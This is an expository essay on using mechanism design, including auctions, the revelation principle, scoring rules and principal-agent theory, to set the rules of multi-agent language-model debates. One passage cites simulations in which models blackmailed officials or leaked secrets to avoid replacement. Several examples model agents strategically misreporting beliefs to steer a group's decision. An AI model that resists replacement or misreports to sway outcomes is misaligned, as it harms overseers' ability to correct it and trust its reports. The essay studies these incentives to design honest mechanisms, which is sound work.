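# Mechanism design for groups of language-model agents: roles, protocols and incentives

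## Mechanism design and language-model agents: the basics

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules. The designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which people with private information and their own aims will bring it about. Most economic analysis instead takes an institution, such as a market or an election, as given and works out what people will do in it. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field of mechanism design in 1960, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with him, did much to develop it. Since 2023, computer scientists have built groups of language-model agents that discuss a question and settle on an answer. Anyone who builds such a group also has to choose who speaks to whom, how messages become a decision, and whether an agent has any incentive to send something other than the information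 it has.

### Messages, types and equilibrium

Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes it, participants send messages to each other or to a central point, and a rule that the designer fixes beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A mechanism has two parts, a message space and an outcome function. Agent *i* picks a message *m*ᵢ from a set *M*ᵢ of allowed messages, and the function *h* turns the whole list into an outcome, *x* = *h*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ). The messages are ballots in an election and numbers in a sealed-bid auction, where the outcome is a winner and what each bidder pays.

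An agent's *type* is what it knows, wants or can do that the designer cannot observe. For a bidder, it is how much the item is worth to her. A *strategy* is a rule that gives a message for every type the agent might have. For example, the strategy "bid half of what the item is worth to me" produces the message 5 when the item is worth 10. A *payoff* is the number that the theory models an agent as maximising, including any reward the mechanism adds. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Designers use equilibria to predict what agents will do, so they compare mechanisms by comparing their equilibria.

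The simplest kind of mechanism, a direct mechanism, asks each agent to report its type. Agents can lie, but the mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if truthful reporting is each agent's best choice. Under dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, truthful reporting is best whatever the other agents do. Under Bayesian incentive compatibility, it is best on average, given what an agent believes about the others' types and provided that the others also report truthfully. A designer can meet the Bayesian condition in more situations, but an agent that misjudges the others, or expects them to lie, may do better by lying.

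### A second-price auction

Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4, and the designer, who does not know these values, wants to give the item to the bidder who values it most. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, first shows why two obvious rules fail. If the item goes free to whoever claims the highest value, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays her own bid, the bidder who values the item at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10, so she will try to bid just above 7, which she cannot do reliably without knowing the other bidders' values.

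William Vickrey's solution of 1961 was to let the highest bidder win and charge her the second-highest bid. With honest bids the first bidder wins, pays 7 and gains 3. A bid of 15 would leave her in the same position, since she would still win and still pay 7. So would a bid of 8. Below 7 she loses the item and gains nothing. Her bid settles whether she wins and has no influence on the price she pays if she does. The same holds against rivals other than these two, as her payoffs show:

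| Her bid (true value 10) | Best rival bid is 7 | Best rival bid is 9 | Best rival bid is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column the honest bid does at least as well as any other. Overbidding changes the result only when it makes her win the item at a price above 10, and underbidding only when it makes her lose an item she could have bought for less than 10. Bidding honestly is therefore a dominant strategy for her, and it is for the other two bidders as well. For example, the bidder who values the item at 7 could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 and lose 3.

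The first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, illustrates the weaker condition. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of them always bids half his value. A bid of *x*, up to one half, then beats him with probability 2*x*, so a rival with value *a* has an expected gain of 2*x*(*a* − *x*), which is largest at *x* = *a*/2. Each bidder therefore does best by bidding half their value if the other does the same, which makes this pair of strategies a Bayesian equilibrium. As in the second-price auction, the item goes to the bidder who values it more, and Nisan calculates that the seller's expected revenue is one third in both auctions. But to find this equilibrium the bidders need to know the distribution of values, which they don't need to know in a second-price auction.

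Vickrey's auction is one of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms. In the usual version, each agent reports what every option is worth to it, the mechanism picks the option with the highest total, and each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. If three agents bid for one item and the second-highest bid is 7, the winner pays 7, because the others would have had 7 between them without her and now have nothing. The losers pay nothing because their presence doesn't change what the others get. Honesty is a dominant strategy because an agent's payoff after the payment equals the chosen option's total value to everybody minus a sum that its own report cannot affect, and the mechanism already maximises that total when the agent is honest.

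The drawback is that the payments can fall short of the cost. Suppose three farmers value a drain at 6, 5 and 4, and it costs 12. They should build it, because its total value of 15 exceeds the cost. Each farmer pays the cost minus the values the other two report, so they pay 3, 2 and 1. These payments total 6, and somebody outside the group has to supply the other 6.

### What the choice of rules can achieve

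Hurwicz's definition allows mechanisms in which agents don't report their types directly. A mechanism may run for many rounds, with offers, replies and bluffs. The *revelation principle* states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism that produces the same outcome, so in theory these complications are optional.

The proof starts from an equilibrium of the old mechanism, in which an agent of type *t* sends some message *m*(*t*). The designer builds a new mechanism that asks for types, works out which message each reported type would have sent, and feeds those messages into the old outcome function. If an agent of type *t* could gain by reporting *t*′, it could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending *m*(*t*′) instead of *m*(*t*), so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium. For the first-price auction above, the new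 mechanism asks both bidders for their values, halves them, and charges the winner the halved figure. Neither bidder has a reason to understate its value, because the mechanism already halves it. If the old strategies were dominant, honesty is a dominant strategy in the new mechanism, and if they formed a Bayesian equilibrium, honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium.

The revelation principle is useful largely for proving that a goal can't be reached. If no incentive-compatible direct mechanism reaches the goal, no equilibrium of a longer protocol does either, whatever turns, rounds or judges it uses. But a mechanism may have several bad equilibria as well as a good one, and the principle doesn't guarantee that agents will reach the good one. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, the Nobel prize's popular account, notes that some equilibria of double auctions, in which buyers and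 sellers both name prices, involve hardly any trade. Nisan notes that mechanisms with many rounds can also greatly reduce communication. In its basic form, the principle also assumes that each agent's type is fixed before the first message, so the proof doesn't cover cases where a language model reaches a new answer by reading another's working.

The auction also relied on payments. Without them, even a simple vote can give an agent a reason to misreport its preferences. Suppose five agents vote on answers A, B and C, with the most votes winning and ties going to C. Two agents put B first and two put C first. The fifth prefers A to B and B to C. If the fifth votes honestly for A, then B and C tie and C wins, which is its worst result. If it votes for B instead, B wins.

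A cleverer voting rule cannot fix this in general. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, applies to any rule that uses the agents' rankings to pick one option. It assumes that there are at least three options, that agents may hold any rankings, and that every option wins under some set of rankings. Under these conditions, if honesty is a dominant strategy for every agent, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular agent's first choice always wins. Without the condition that every option can win, a rule could avoid dictatorship by listing three options and only ever choosing between two. With two options the theorem does not apply, and majority voting is incentive-compatible, because a vote for the option an agent likes less can only help that option.

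A designer can get around this limit by adding payments, by settling for the Bayesian condition, or by working in settings where some preference rankings never occur. The last case matters for groups of language-model agents. If they all prefer the correct answer to any other, their preferences don't conflict, and they differ only in what each has worked out. Economists call the corresponding auction model "common value", meaning that the item is worth the same to every bidder but each has only a partial signal of how much. Nisan warns that most results for private values stop holding once one bidder's value depends on what other bidders know. Rewards for accurate beliefs, such as proper scoring rules, fit that situation better than an auction does.

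### Language-model agents and the debate loop

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model working on a task. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The model reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result, and goes on. The instructions, the messages so far and the tool results all have to fit in the *context window*, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. Space there is scarce, because models recall material less accurately as the window fills up.

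Two agents usually run on the same model and differ in their contexts. An agent's type, the economists' term for its private information, consists largely of the instructions, documents and search results in its context that the other agents have not seen. Anthropic describes systems in which a lead agent sends out sub-agents, each of which may process tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and return a summary of perhaps one or two thousand. Almost everything a sub-agent has read stays private unless the summary mentions it.

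The best-known form of discussion between agents is *multi-agent debate*. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrated it with a school math problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there in total? The right answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

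In the first round, two agents, both copies of one model, answered without seeing each other's work. Agent 1 muddled the algebra, resorted to trial and error and got 225. Agent 2 got 595. The program then added each agent's full reply to the other's context as additional information and asked both for an updated answer. In the second round, Agent 2 stayed at 595. Agent 1 accepted that there were 140 rubies but mistakenly subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds, got 245 and answered 560. After another exchange, both answered 595 in the third round, and that was the group's answer.

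In a debate, each agent answers alone, reads the other agents' answers and revises its own, then repeats the reading and revising until the debate ends. In most of their experiments, Du and colleagues used three agents and two rounds, on a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. Debate beat a single agent on all six of their tasks. In some cases, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group ended on the right one. In others, the agents converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

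Nothing in the loop rewards or penalises the agents. Du and colleagues remark that debate "can be seen as a multi-agent game", but they specify no payoffs, so one cannot say what an equilibrium would be. They influence the agents' behaviour through the wording of the prompt. They found the agents rather "agreeable", perhaps as a result of training on human feedback, and prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. The design gives Agent 1 no incentive to report its honest best attempt rather than copy its neighbour or defend 225 to the end. Hurwicz's field began in much the same way. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, early work compared mechanisms mainly by how much communication and computation they required, and his 1972 paper introduced incentives.

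Later debate systems mostly followed this pattern. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. In 81.5% of the designs, all the agents in a debate ran on the same model; in 72.2%, every agent could communicate with every other; and in 86.1%, agents passed messages to each other word for word. Its taxonomy covers the participants, their interaction and how they reach agreement, but not what a participant stands to gain. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) observes that the goal usually comes from an external assessor, whose criterion determines the value of the exchange.

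Leaving incentives out may be a fair simplification when the agents are identical copies with identical instructions. It is harder to defend once a designer tells one agent to win the argument, or tells them all to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) attributes the failures of competitive and consensus-seeking debates to incentives that do not favour the truth. In its analysis, competition produces uninformative messages, while pressure to agree discards disagreements that a judge could have used. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) returns to the economists' formulation, in which each agent has its own reward function and a mechanism of rewards or transfers is meant to align those functions with the welfare of the whole group.

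## Writing a discussion between agents as a mechanism

Suppose a web service goes down, and the cause is either fault A in its database or fault B in its network. Three agents investigate, each with access to different logs, and assign A probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. If each agent votes for the cause it considers more likely, B wins by two votes to one. If the designer instead asks for the probabilities and picks A whenever their average exceeds 0.5, A wins with an average of 0.567. The agents hold the same beliefs in both cases and report them honestly.

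The better answer depends on how the agents formed their beliefs. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and the three sets of logs are independent evidence, Bayes' rule combines the beliefs by multiplying their odds. The first agent's odds on A are 9 to 1 and the other two agents' are 2 to 3, so the combined odds are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The vote gets this wrong because it gives a belief of 0.9 the same weight as one of 0.51. But if the first agent is overconfident and its logs justify only 0.6, the combined odds on A are 2 to 3, and B is the better answer.

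### The parts of the description

To treat this discussion as a mechanism, a designer has to write down the agents' types, their roles, the protocol, the decision rule and the payoffs.

An agent's type covers more than the text in its context. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) defines an AI agent's type as four items: the actions it can take, its payoff, its beliefs about the world, and how informative a signal it will receive. For the first agent, the designer may need only the number 0.9, which summarizes what the logs show. For the second, the designer also needs the payoff, because the agent's prompt tells it to look after the database team and so it gains when the group blames the network. If it reports 0 instead of 0.4, the average falls to 0.433 and B wins. Any report below 0.2 would have the same effect.

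The allowed messages might be either of two votes, any number from 0 to 1, or any text up to some length. Which messages are allowed can also depend on the agent's type. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can conceal a capability but can't fake one, since a weak model cannot pass a hard test by pretending. Evidence often works the same way. If the designer requires every agent to attach the log lines behind its number and can check them, the second agent can leave out lines that point to A but cannot invent lines that point to B.

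A role fixes what an agent sees, what it may send and what it decides. A persona is only text in the prompt. Telling the third agent that it is a cautious engineer may alter what it writes, but it doesn't change what the agent can see, send or decide. Letting it read the other two reports and name the fault makes it a judge. Motger and colleagues found a judge in 38.4% of the debate designs they reviewed, a summariser in 21.9%, and a leader, who manages turns and speakers, in 17.2%. A summariser with no vote may still determine the outcome through what it leaves out, for example if it tells the group that "two of three agents favour B" and omits the 0.9.

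Motger and colleagues represent the protocol as a graph whose nodes are the agents. An arrow from *u* to *v* means that *u* can send messages to *v*, and the set of active arrows *E*(*t*) may change from one step *t* to the next. Game theorists would instead draw a tree, which also shows what each agent knows when it speaks. In *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021), each node is a state of the discussion at which some agent has to act, and the branches are its possible messages. Nodes that the agent cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and a strategy gives one action for each information set. If the third agent speaks last and has seen both earlier votes, it has four information sets, one for each pair of votes, but if it has seen neither, it has only one.

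The decision rule *g* turns the final messages into an outcome, *x* = *g*(*m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃). The payoff of agent *i* is *u*ᵢ(*x*, *θ*) + *r*ᵢ(*m*, *θ*), where *θ* is the true cause, *u*ᵢ is what the agent gets from the outcome itself, and *r*ᵢ is any reward that the mechanism adds. The example has no added rewards. The first and third agents get 1 if *x* = *θ* and 0 otherwise, while the second gets 1 if *x* = B.

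### The survey's taxonomy and what it leaves out

Most of these parts fit into the taxonomy of Motger and colleagues. Its first dimension, participants, covers personas, roles and the underlying models. The second, interaction, covers who is connected to whom, the order and format of messages, and how much of the past an agent can look up. The third, agreement, covers who has authority over the final answer and how they reach it.

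| Part of the mechanism | In the fault example | Place in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Types | What each agent's logs show, and whom it works for | Partly under participants and partly under interaction |
| Roles | Three voters, or two witnesses and a judge | Participants |
| Protocol | All three report at once, unseen by the others | Interaction |
| Decision rule | Majority vote or average | Agreement |
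| Payoffs | The second agent gains if the group picks B | None |

The taxonomy is precise enough to build a system from. Motger and colleagues use it to specify three variants of ChatEval, a system in which three agents debate an evaluation. The agents speak one after another in the first variant and simultaneously in the second. The third adds a summariser, which raises the number of links from six to nine. In all three, the group takes a majority vote if the output is a category and an average if it is a number. In the fault example, a designer who followed ChatEval would therefore get B by asking "which fault?" and A by asking "how likely is fault A?"

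The survey has no separate dimension for payoffs, but it describes three features that could each give an agent a reason to send one message rather than another. Under personas, Motger and colleagues list *stances*, such as prosecution and defence, which determine what an agent argues for. Under message format, they mention a system by Park and colleagues that turns a verifier's scores into rewards for training. Under changing connections, they describe DyLAN, which selects agents from a pool of candidates and switches some of them off while the group is working.

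An earlier survey, *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025), does include an objective in its description of an agent, along with the model, environment, input and output. It classifies interactions as cooperation, competition or a mixture. For question answering, its example of an objective is to minimise the cross-entropy between the agent's answer and the true one, which measures how little probability the model gave to the truth. A training program can minimise this, but an agent in a debate cannot calculate it because it doesn't know the true answer. So even when the description includes an objective, it can be unclear what the agent stands to gain from the discussion.

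### Three meanings of payoff

The simplest kind of payoff is a goal stated in the prompt. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, gave each model a system prompt with its role in a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs, and a target such as maximising social welfare. The designer can change such a goal in seconds, but the model may not pursue it exactly. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put private valuations into the prompts of two models and ran a truthful Vickrey-style auction 30 times with each. One model bid its exact value every time. The other usually came close but was exact in only 3.3% of trials. The item still went to the right bidder every time, so the inexact bids may show only that the second model was imprecise about differences that seldom matter in such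 an auction.

The second kind is a reward used in training. Huh and Mohapatra also fine-tuned their models, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a question about the game, −1 for a wrong one, and ratings from 0 to 10 by an evaluator model. These rewards change the model's weights and so its later behavior, but the agent no longer receives them once training ends. Announcing a new scoring formula to a trained model changes only its prompt, and the old reward may still shape what it does. Bergemann and colleagues add that the preferences models acquire from pretraining and later rounds of reward are often opaque.

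The third kind is credit that determines whether the designer uses the agent again, or with what permissions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) treats future authorisation as an incentive in its own right, because an agent can be rewarded or punished for today's report through the tools it may use tomorrow. This works as an incentive only if the agent knows about the rule and gives weight to its own future use. In 94.7% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, agents have access only to the current debate, so they can't learn from experience that the designer drops agents for wrong answers. Dropping agents can still improve the group even if none of them adjusts its behaviour, because the remaining agents may be better.

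An agent's prompt, training and operator can give it conflicting incentives. The second agent's prompt favours the database team, which gives it a reason to report 0. Its training may have rewarded accuracy, and its operator may retire agents that blame the wrong fault, both of which may favour 0.4. In the theory, the agent's payoff is whichever number best predicts its choices. Bergemann and colleagues call this the revealed-preference view, on which an AI system has preferences in the sense that its choices are coherent enough to look *as if* they maximised something. On that view, a designer can write "gains when the group chooses B" into the model only after checking that the agent acts that way.

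### Speaking in turn and seeing less

So far all three agents have reported at the same time. In the survey, 47.0% of designs work this way and 42.4% have agents speak in sequence. Motger and colleagues warn that early speakers can anchor later ones, and that researchers seldom control for speaking order.

Order matters even among honest agents that reason well. Suppose the first agent announces a probability of 0.9 for A, or odds of 9 to 1. The second combines this with its own evidence, gets odds of 6 to 1, and announces 0.857. If the third knows that this figure already includes the first agent's evidence, it correctly gets 4 to 1. If it treats the two announcements as independent, it counts the first agent's logs twice and gets 9 × 6 × 2/3 = 36 to 1, or 0.973. Both results favor A, but the second makes the group far too confident. Instructing each agent to report only what its own logs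 show would avoid the error.

Speaking last helps the agent that wants B. After hearing 0.9 and 0.4, it can report 0.19, which looks much less suspicious than 0 and still brings the average down to 0.497, so B wins. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example from trade in which hearing the other side first creates the incentive to lie. An item is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 100 or 20 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely, and both report their values to a mediator. In Myerson's plan, a seller who reports 0 sells at 50 if the buyer reports 100, and with probability 5/6 at 20 if the buyer reports 20. A seller who reports 80 sells only if the buyer reports 100, with probability 5/6 and at a price of 80. A seller whose true value is 0 expects to gain 33.33 whether he reports honestly or lies, so honesty is an equilibrium. But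 if he first hears that the buyer has reported 100, he gains 50 by reporting honestly and an expected 66.67 by lying.

A designer can change the result by choosing which reports each agent sees. Suppose the agents are in a ring, where the second sees only the first's report, the third sees only the second's, and the first sees only the third's, and each moves halfway towards the report it sees. After one round they are at 0.65, 0.65 and 0.4, and a majority vote now picks A. With more rounds, they all approach the original average of 0.567. If instead the other two see the first agent's report and it sees neither of theirs, all three approach 0.9. If the first agent sees both of their reports and they see no other reports, all three approach 0.4 and B wins under either decision rule.

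Real agents may not move halfway. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports an experiment in which three language-model agents in such a ring discussed a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was COVID. In DeGroot's standard model of opinion dynamics, people average their neighbours' views. Friedkin and Johnsen's model, also standard, has them give some weight to their own first opinion as well. Under either model, no belief can leave the range of the starting values, but in the experiment the probability of COVID rose above every agent's starting value. Such a rise can be correct when agents pool evidence. For example, two agents at 0.7 with independent evidence should both move to 0.845. But the rise could also come from counting evidence twice, and the beliefs alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

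### Questions that now have a definite form

With all the parts written down, some loose questions about group discussion become questions with answers.

- Is honesty an equilibrium? Under averaging it is not, because the second agent gets 0 from reporting 0.4 and 1 from reporting 0. A shared wish for the right answer doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose the other two agents report 0.3 and 0.25. The average is then 0.483 and the group picks B, although the combined odds are 9 to 7 on A. The first agent would serve the group better by exaggerating its 0.9 to 1, which lifts the average to 0.517.
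- Which outcomes can any rule achieve? Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, trace this question to Hurwicz and state Maskin's condition for it: if a rule selects an outcome in one state of the world, it must still select it in any state where the outcome has not fallen in any agent's ranking. If all three agents were partisans, with one always preferring A and two always preferring B, their rankings would be the same whichever fault was the true one. Without rewards, no mechanism could then have the true fault as its only equilibrium outcome in both cases.
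- Does the decision rule matter once the agents talk? If the three agents exchange their logs and reason correctly, they all end at 0.8, and voting and averaging both give A. The rule matters to the extent that talk leaves them apart.
- How much must the agents communicate? A vote takes one bit and a probability to two decimal places takes seven, while the logs may run to thousands of words. One can ask for the least that gets the right answer, and separately for the least that gets it while keeping honesty in each agent's interest.
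- Does a role change the result? With the third agent as judge, honest reports from the others lead to A. With the second agent as judge, the group gets B whatever anyone reports. To test a role, a designer should hold the logs, prompts and payoffs fixed and change only the rights. Otherwise the effect of a persona may pass for the effect of a role.
- Can a coalition gain? Equilibrium rules out only gains from departing alone. Suppose the second and third agents both believed A with probability 0.7 and both wanted B. If one of them reported 0, the average would still be 0.533 and A would win. If both did, it would be 0.3.

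In the second question, the second agent is a lone partisan that prefers B whatever its logs show. If its report could ever change the outcome, it would always send the report that favours B. So if honesty is to be its best choice whatever the others report, and the designer has no rewards to offer, the outcome can't depend on its report at all. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) relies on the same fact about an agent who prefers one outcome regardless of what it knows. The designer's best course is to ignore the second agent and combine the other two beliefs, which gives 6 to 1 on A but loses whatever information the second agent's logs would have added.

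Averaging has a related weakness when every agent is a partisan. Each agent does best by reporting 0 or 1, because a more extreme report can only move the average in that agent's favor. The average then exceeds one half exactly when most reports are 1, so the procedure becomes a majority vote.

### Free text and the revelation principle

Most agents in debates write free text. A 500-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can take 10²⁵⁰⁰ different forms. In theory, these replies still form a message space, so by the revelation principle, any outcome that a free-text debate achieves in equilibrium could also be achieved by honest reports to a trusted mediator. In the fault example, the mediator would read all three sets of logs and know whom each agent works for.

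The revelation principle gives a necessary condition, though readers often take it for a sufficient one, as *A Revelation Principle* (1993) points out. The direct mechanism may also have bad equilibria, and Whitmeyer's central example shows how an extra message can remove them. Two agents each have one of two types, and each wants to be truthful if the other is truthful and to lie if the other lies. If they can only report a type, both telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is both lying, which is worse for the designer. Whitmeyer adds a third message, C, with payoffs that make C better than any lie and, once nobody lies, make the truth better than C. Both telling the truth is then the only equilibrium. No direct mechanism in the example can achieve this, because any that gives the designer the best payoff also has the lying equilibrium. Whitmeyer concludes that the principle holds in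 every setting only if the designer assumes that agents will play the equilibrium the designer prefers.

The result changes if the designer can pay and charge freely and payments simply add to everyone's payoff. Whitmeyer proves that, in this case, a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful can come arbitrarily close to the payoff from any equilibrium of any mechanism. But the designer may not have the payments that a direct mechanism needs. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies rules under which agents inflate their reports to win approval. These rules have an honest equivalent, but it must charge the agent a fixed amount for each approval, which the original rules did not. A designer of debates who can only rewrite prompts often cannot impose such a charge.

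Conversation can also reduce the amount of communication needed. Rubinstein and colleagues construct a case with two players, in which Bob's type is a string of *n* bits and Alice's type mainly picks out one position in it. In a direct mechanism Bob reports the whole string, but in a conversation Alice can name the position and Bob can announce the outcome, which takes a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of *n*. For a string of a million bits, a few dozen bits are enough. Language-model agents are often in Bob's position, because they have read a long file in which one line matters to someone else. Conitzer and Sandholm had already proved in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004) that mechanisms with several steps can reduce exponential communication and computation to linear.

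Incentives can eliminate the saving in communication. In the same example, Alice will follow the protocol only if the mechanism pays her the right amount for each outcome, and those amounts depend on essentially all of Bob's string. Any version that gives Alice and Bob each a reason to cooperate, even if only when the other does, again needs communication proportional to *n*. Rubinstein and colleagues show that this gap is as large as possible. They designed the example to be hard, and ordinary debates may be very different. If all the agents want the right answer and need no payments, Alice and Bob can keep the short conversation.

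Some tasks require a lot of communication under any protocol. Nisan and Segal, in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, prove that to divide *L* items between two agents in the most valuable way, the messages must reveal a price for each of the 2*ᴸ* − 1 possible bundles. For 30 items that is more than a billion prices, so an agent system that handles such a problem in a few pages of text must either miss the best division in some cases or rely on special structure in the agents' values.

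Limited reasoning is a further difficulty, because the standard theory assumes that an agent knows its type before it speaks. The first agent arrived at its belief of 0.9 only after reading its logs for some time. In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm study agents who must spend effort to work out their own preferences, and they treat the choice of what to think about as part of an agent's strategy. Their main result on truthful revelation in such settings is an impossibility. An agent might, for example, stop reading early because it expects another agent to do the work, and then honestly report a poorly informed belief. The mediator has a similar problem, since the logs may not all fit in one context window. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) notes that the revelation principle need not hold when the designer may elicit only a limited amount of information.

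The revelation principle may not apply to a discussion with several stages, even when agents lose nothing by thinking longer. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that the principle fails in general in multistage games under at least one standard notion of equilibrium. Tian proves a version for AI agents that report, receive new information and then act. It requires truthful reports and also that no agent has a reason to combine a false report with a different action afterwards. The fault example would need this stronger condition if the second agent also carried out the repair.

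A designer can also choose a message format between free text and a single number. Albayaydh and Zhao limited negotiating agents to typed messages, such as an offer, a counter-offer or an acceptance, in a fixed order of turns. Every negotiation then ended in agreement, compared with about 97% and 93.3% for the two models in unrestricted dialogue. With 30 trials per condition, that is a difference of one or two negotiations. A firmer advantage is that a program can check a typed message against the rules, and an analyst can list the alternatives an agent had. The three investigators could similarly use a form with one field for the probability and another for the log lines that support it. The form would show the others why the first agent reports 0.9, and the second agent would have to support a report of 0 with evidence it does not have.

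## The case for rewarding honest reports

In the fault example, the second agent gains if the group blames the network, and nobody else has read its logs, so it reports 0 instead of 0.4. Economists have studied this combination of hidden information and differing goals since the 1970s as the *principal–agent problem*. A principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. The usual remedy is to pay the agent so that doing what the principal wants is also best for the agent. For a group of language-model agents, that means rewarding reports that turn out to be accurate.

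### Supervisors and sub-agents

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that any system in which a supervising agent hands out subtasks fits this description if the agents' goals can diverge. The supervisor doesn't automatically see what its sub-agents have read. Reading every tool call, document and line of reasoning would fill its context window and defeat the purpose of delegating. Even a complete record may not be enough, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the computation that produced its answer.

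The cited evidence that goals diverge comes from simulations in which models from several developers blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The experimenters created those conflicts deliberately, so the results don't indicate how often an ordinary sub-agent has aims of its own. But the case for rewarding honest reports also holds for much milder conflicts, because an agent that gains when a supervisor uses its work has a reason to exaggerate the work's quality.

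Hidden information can cause two problems for a principal. *Adverse selection* arises before an agent gets a job, when the principal can't tell what the agent is like. In the standard example, buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw, and the average quality falls. A supervisor has the same problem if every sub-agent claims to be an expert. *Moral hazard* arises after the agent gets the job, when the principal can't see what it does. An investigator that skims its logs and reports 0.5 looks just like one that read everything and found the evidence balanced.

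Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. A miner who works hard makes a good find with probability 2/3, and one who shirks with probability 1/3. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, so the owner pays the minimum wage of zero and expects a profit of $1,000. The owner can't see how hard the miner works, but can see the gold and offer a $100 bonus for a good find. The bonus makes hard work worth an extra $33 to the miner on average, which is enough if the effort costs no more than that. The owner's expected profit then rises to $1,433.

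Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a similar situation for language models. An agent can either collect a reward of 0.35 for itself or pay a fee to uncover a hazard in another agent's task, which gives the pair a benefit of 1. With a fee of 0.10, an agent that checks gives up 0.45, including the forgone reward. The pair still gains, but an agent that receives less than 0.45 of the benefit does better to skip the check. Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour, varied the fee and the share, and collected 3,015 decisions from each model. The payoffs predicted some models' behaviour well and others' poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra started checking more than half the time at close to the predicted share, with average errors between 0.013 and 0.030. Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 checked more than half the time at every share. Even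 Opus checked in 46.3% of the decisions in which it lost by doing so, although it had answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

Rauba and colleagues defend applying a theory of rational maximisers to language models. They argue that rationality is a simplification for people too, and that it fits language-model agents better because developers train them to optimise objectives. The second argument is weak, since the training objective need not be the payoff that a designer announces later. They respond better to the objection that technology will eventually let supervisors see everything, pointing out that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring cost nothing. They concede that it is unclear what counts as a contract with a language model, and suggest treating the model's public release as the moment of signing.

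### Proper scoring rules

The mine owner can pay for gold. When an agent's product is a probability, a designer can pay for accuracy once the truth is known. A *proper scoring rule* is a reward for a stated probability whose expected value is highest when the agent states its true belief, and it is *strictly* proper if every other report has a lower expected value. The economist Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, traces the quadratic rule to a 1950 paper by Brier. In one common form, an agent that reports *r* receives *S*(*r*, *y*) = 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent believes that the event has probability *q*, its expected score is

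*q*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *q*)[1 − *r*²]

= 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is largest when *r* = *q*, so honesty is optimal. An agent whose report differs from its belief by *d* loses *d*² on average. An agent with a belief of 0.60 expects 0.76 if it reports 0.60, 0.7575 if it reports 0.65, and 0.60 if it claims to be certain.

Rules that look just as reasonable can fail to reward honesty. Suppose the designer pays 1 minus the distance between the report and the truth, without squaring it. The same agent then expects 0.52 for an honest report and 0.60 for a report of 1, so it claims to be certain. Any agent with a belief above one half would do the same.

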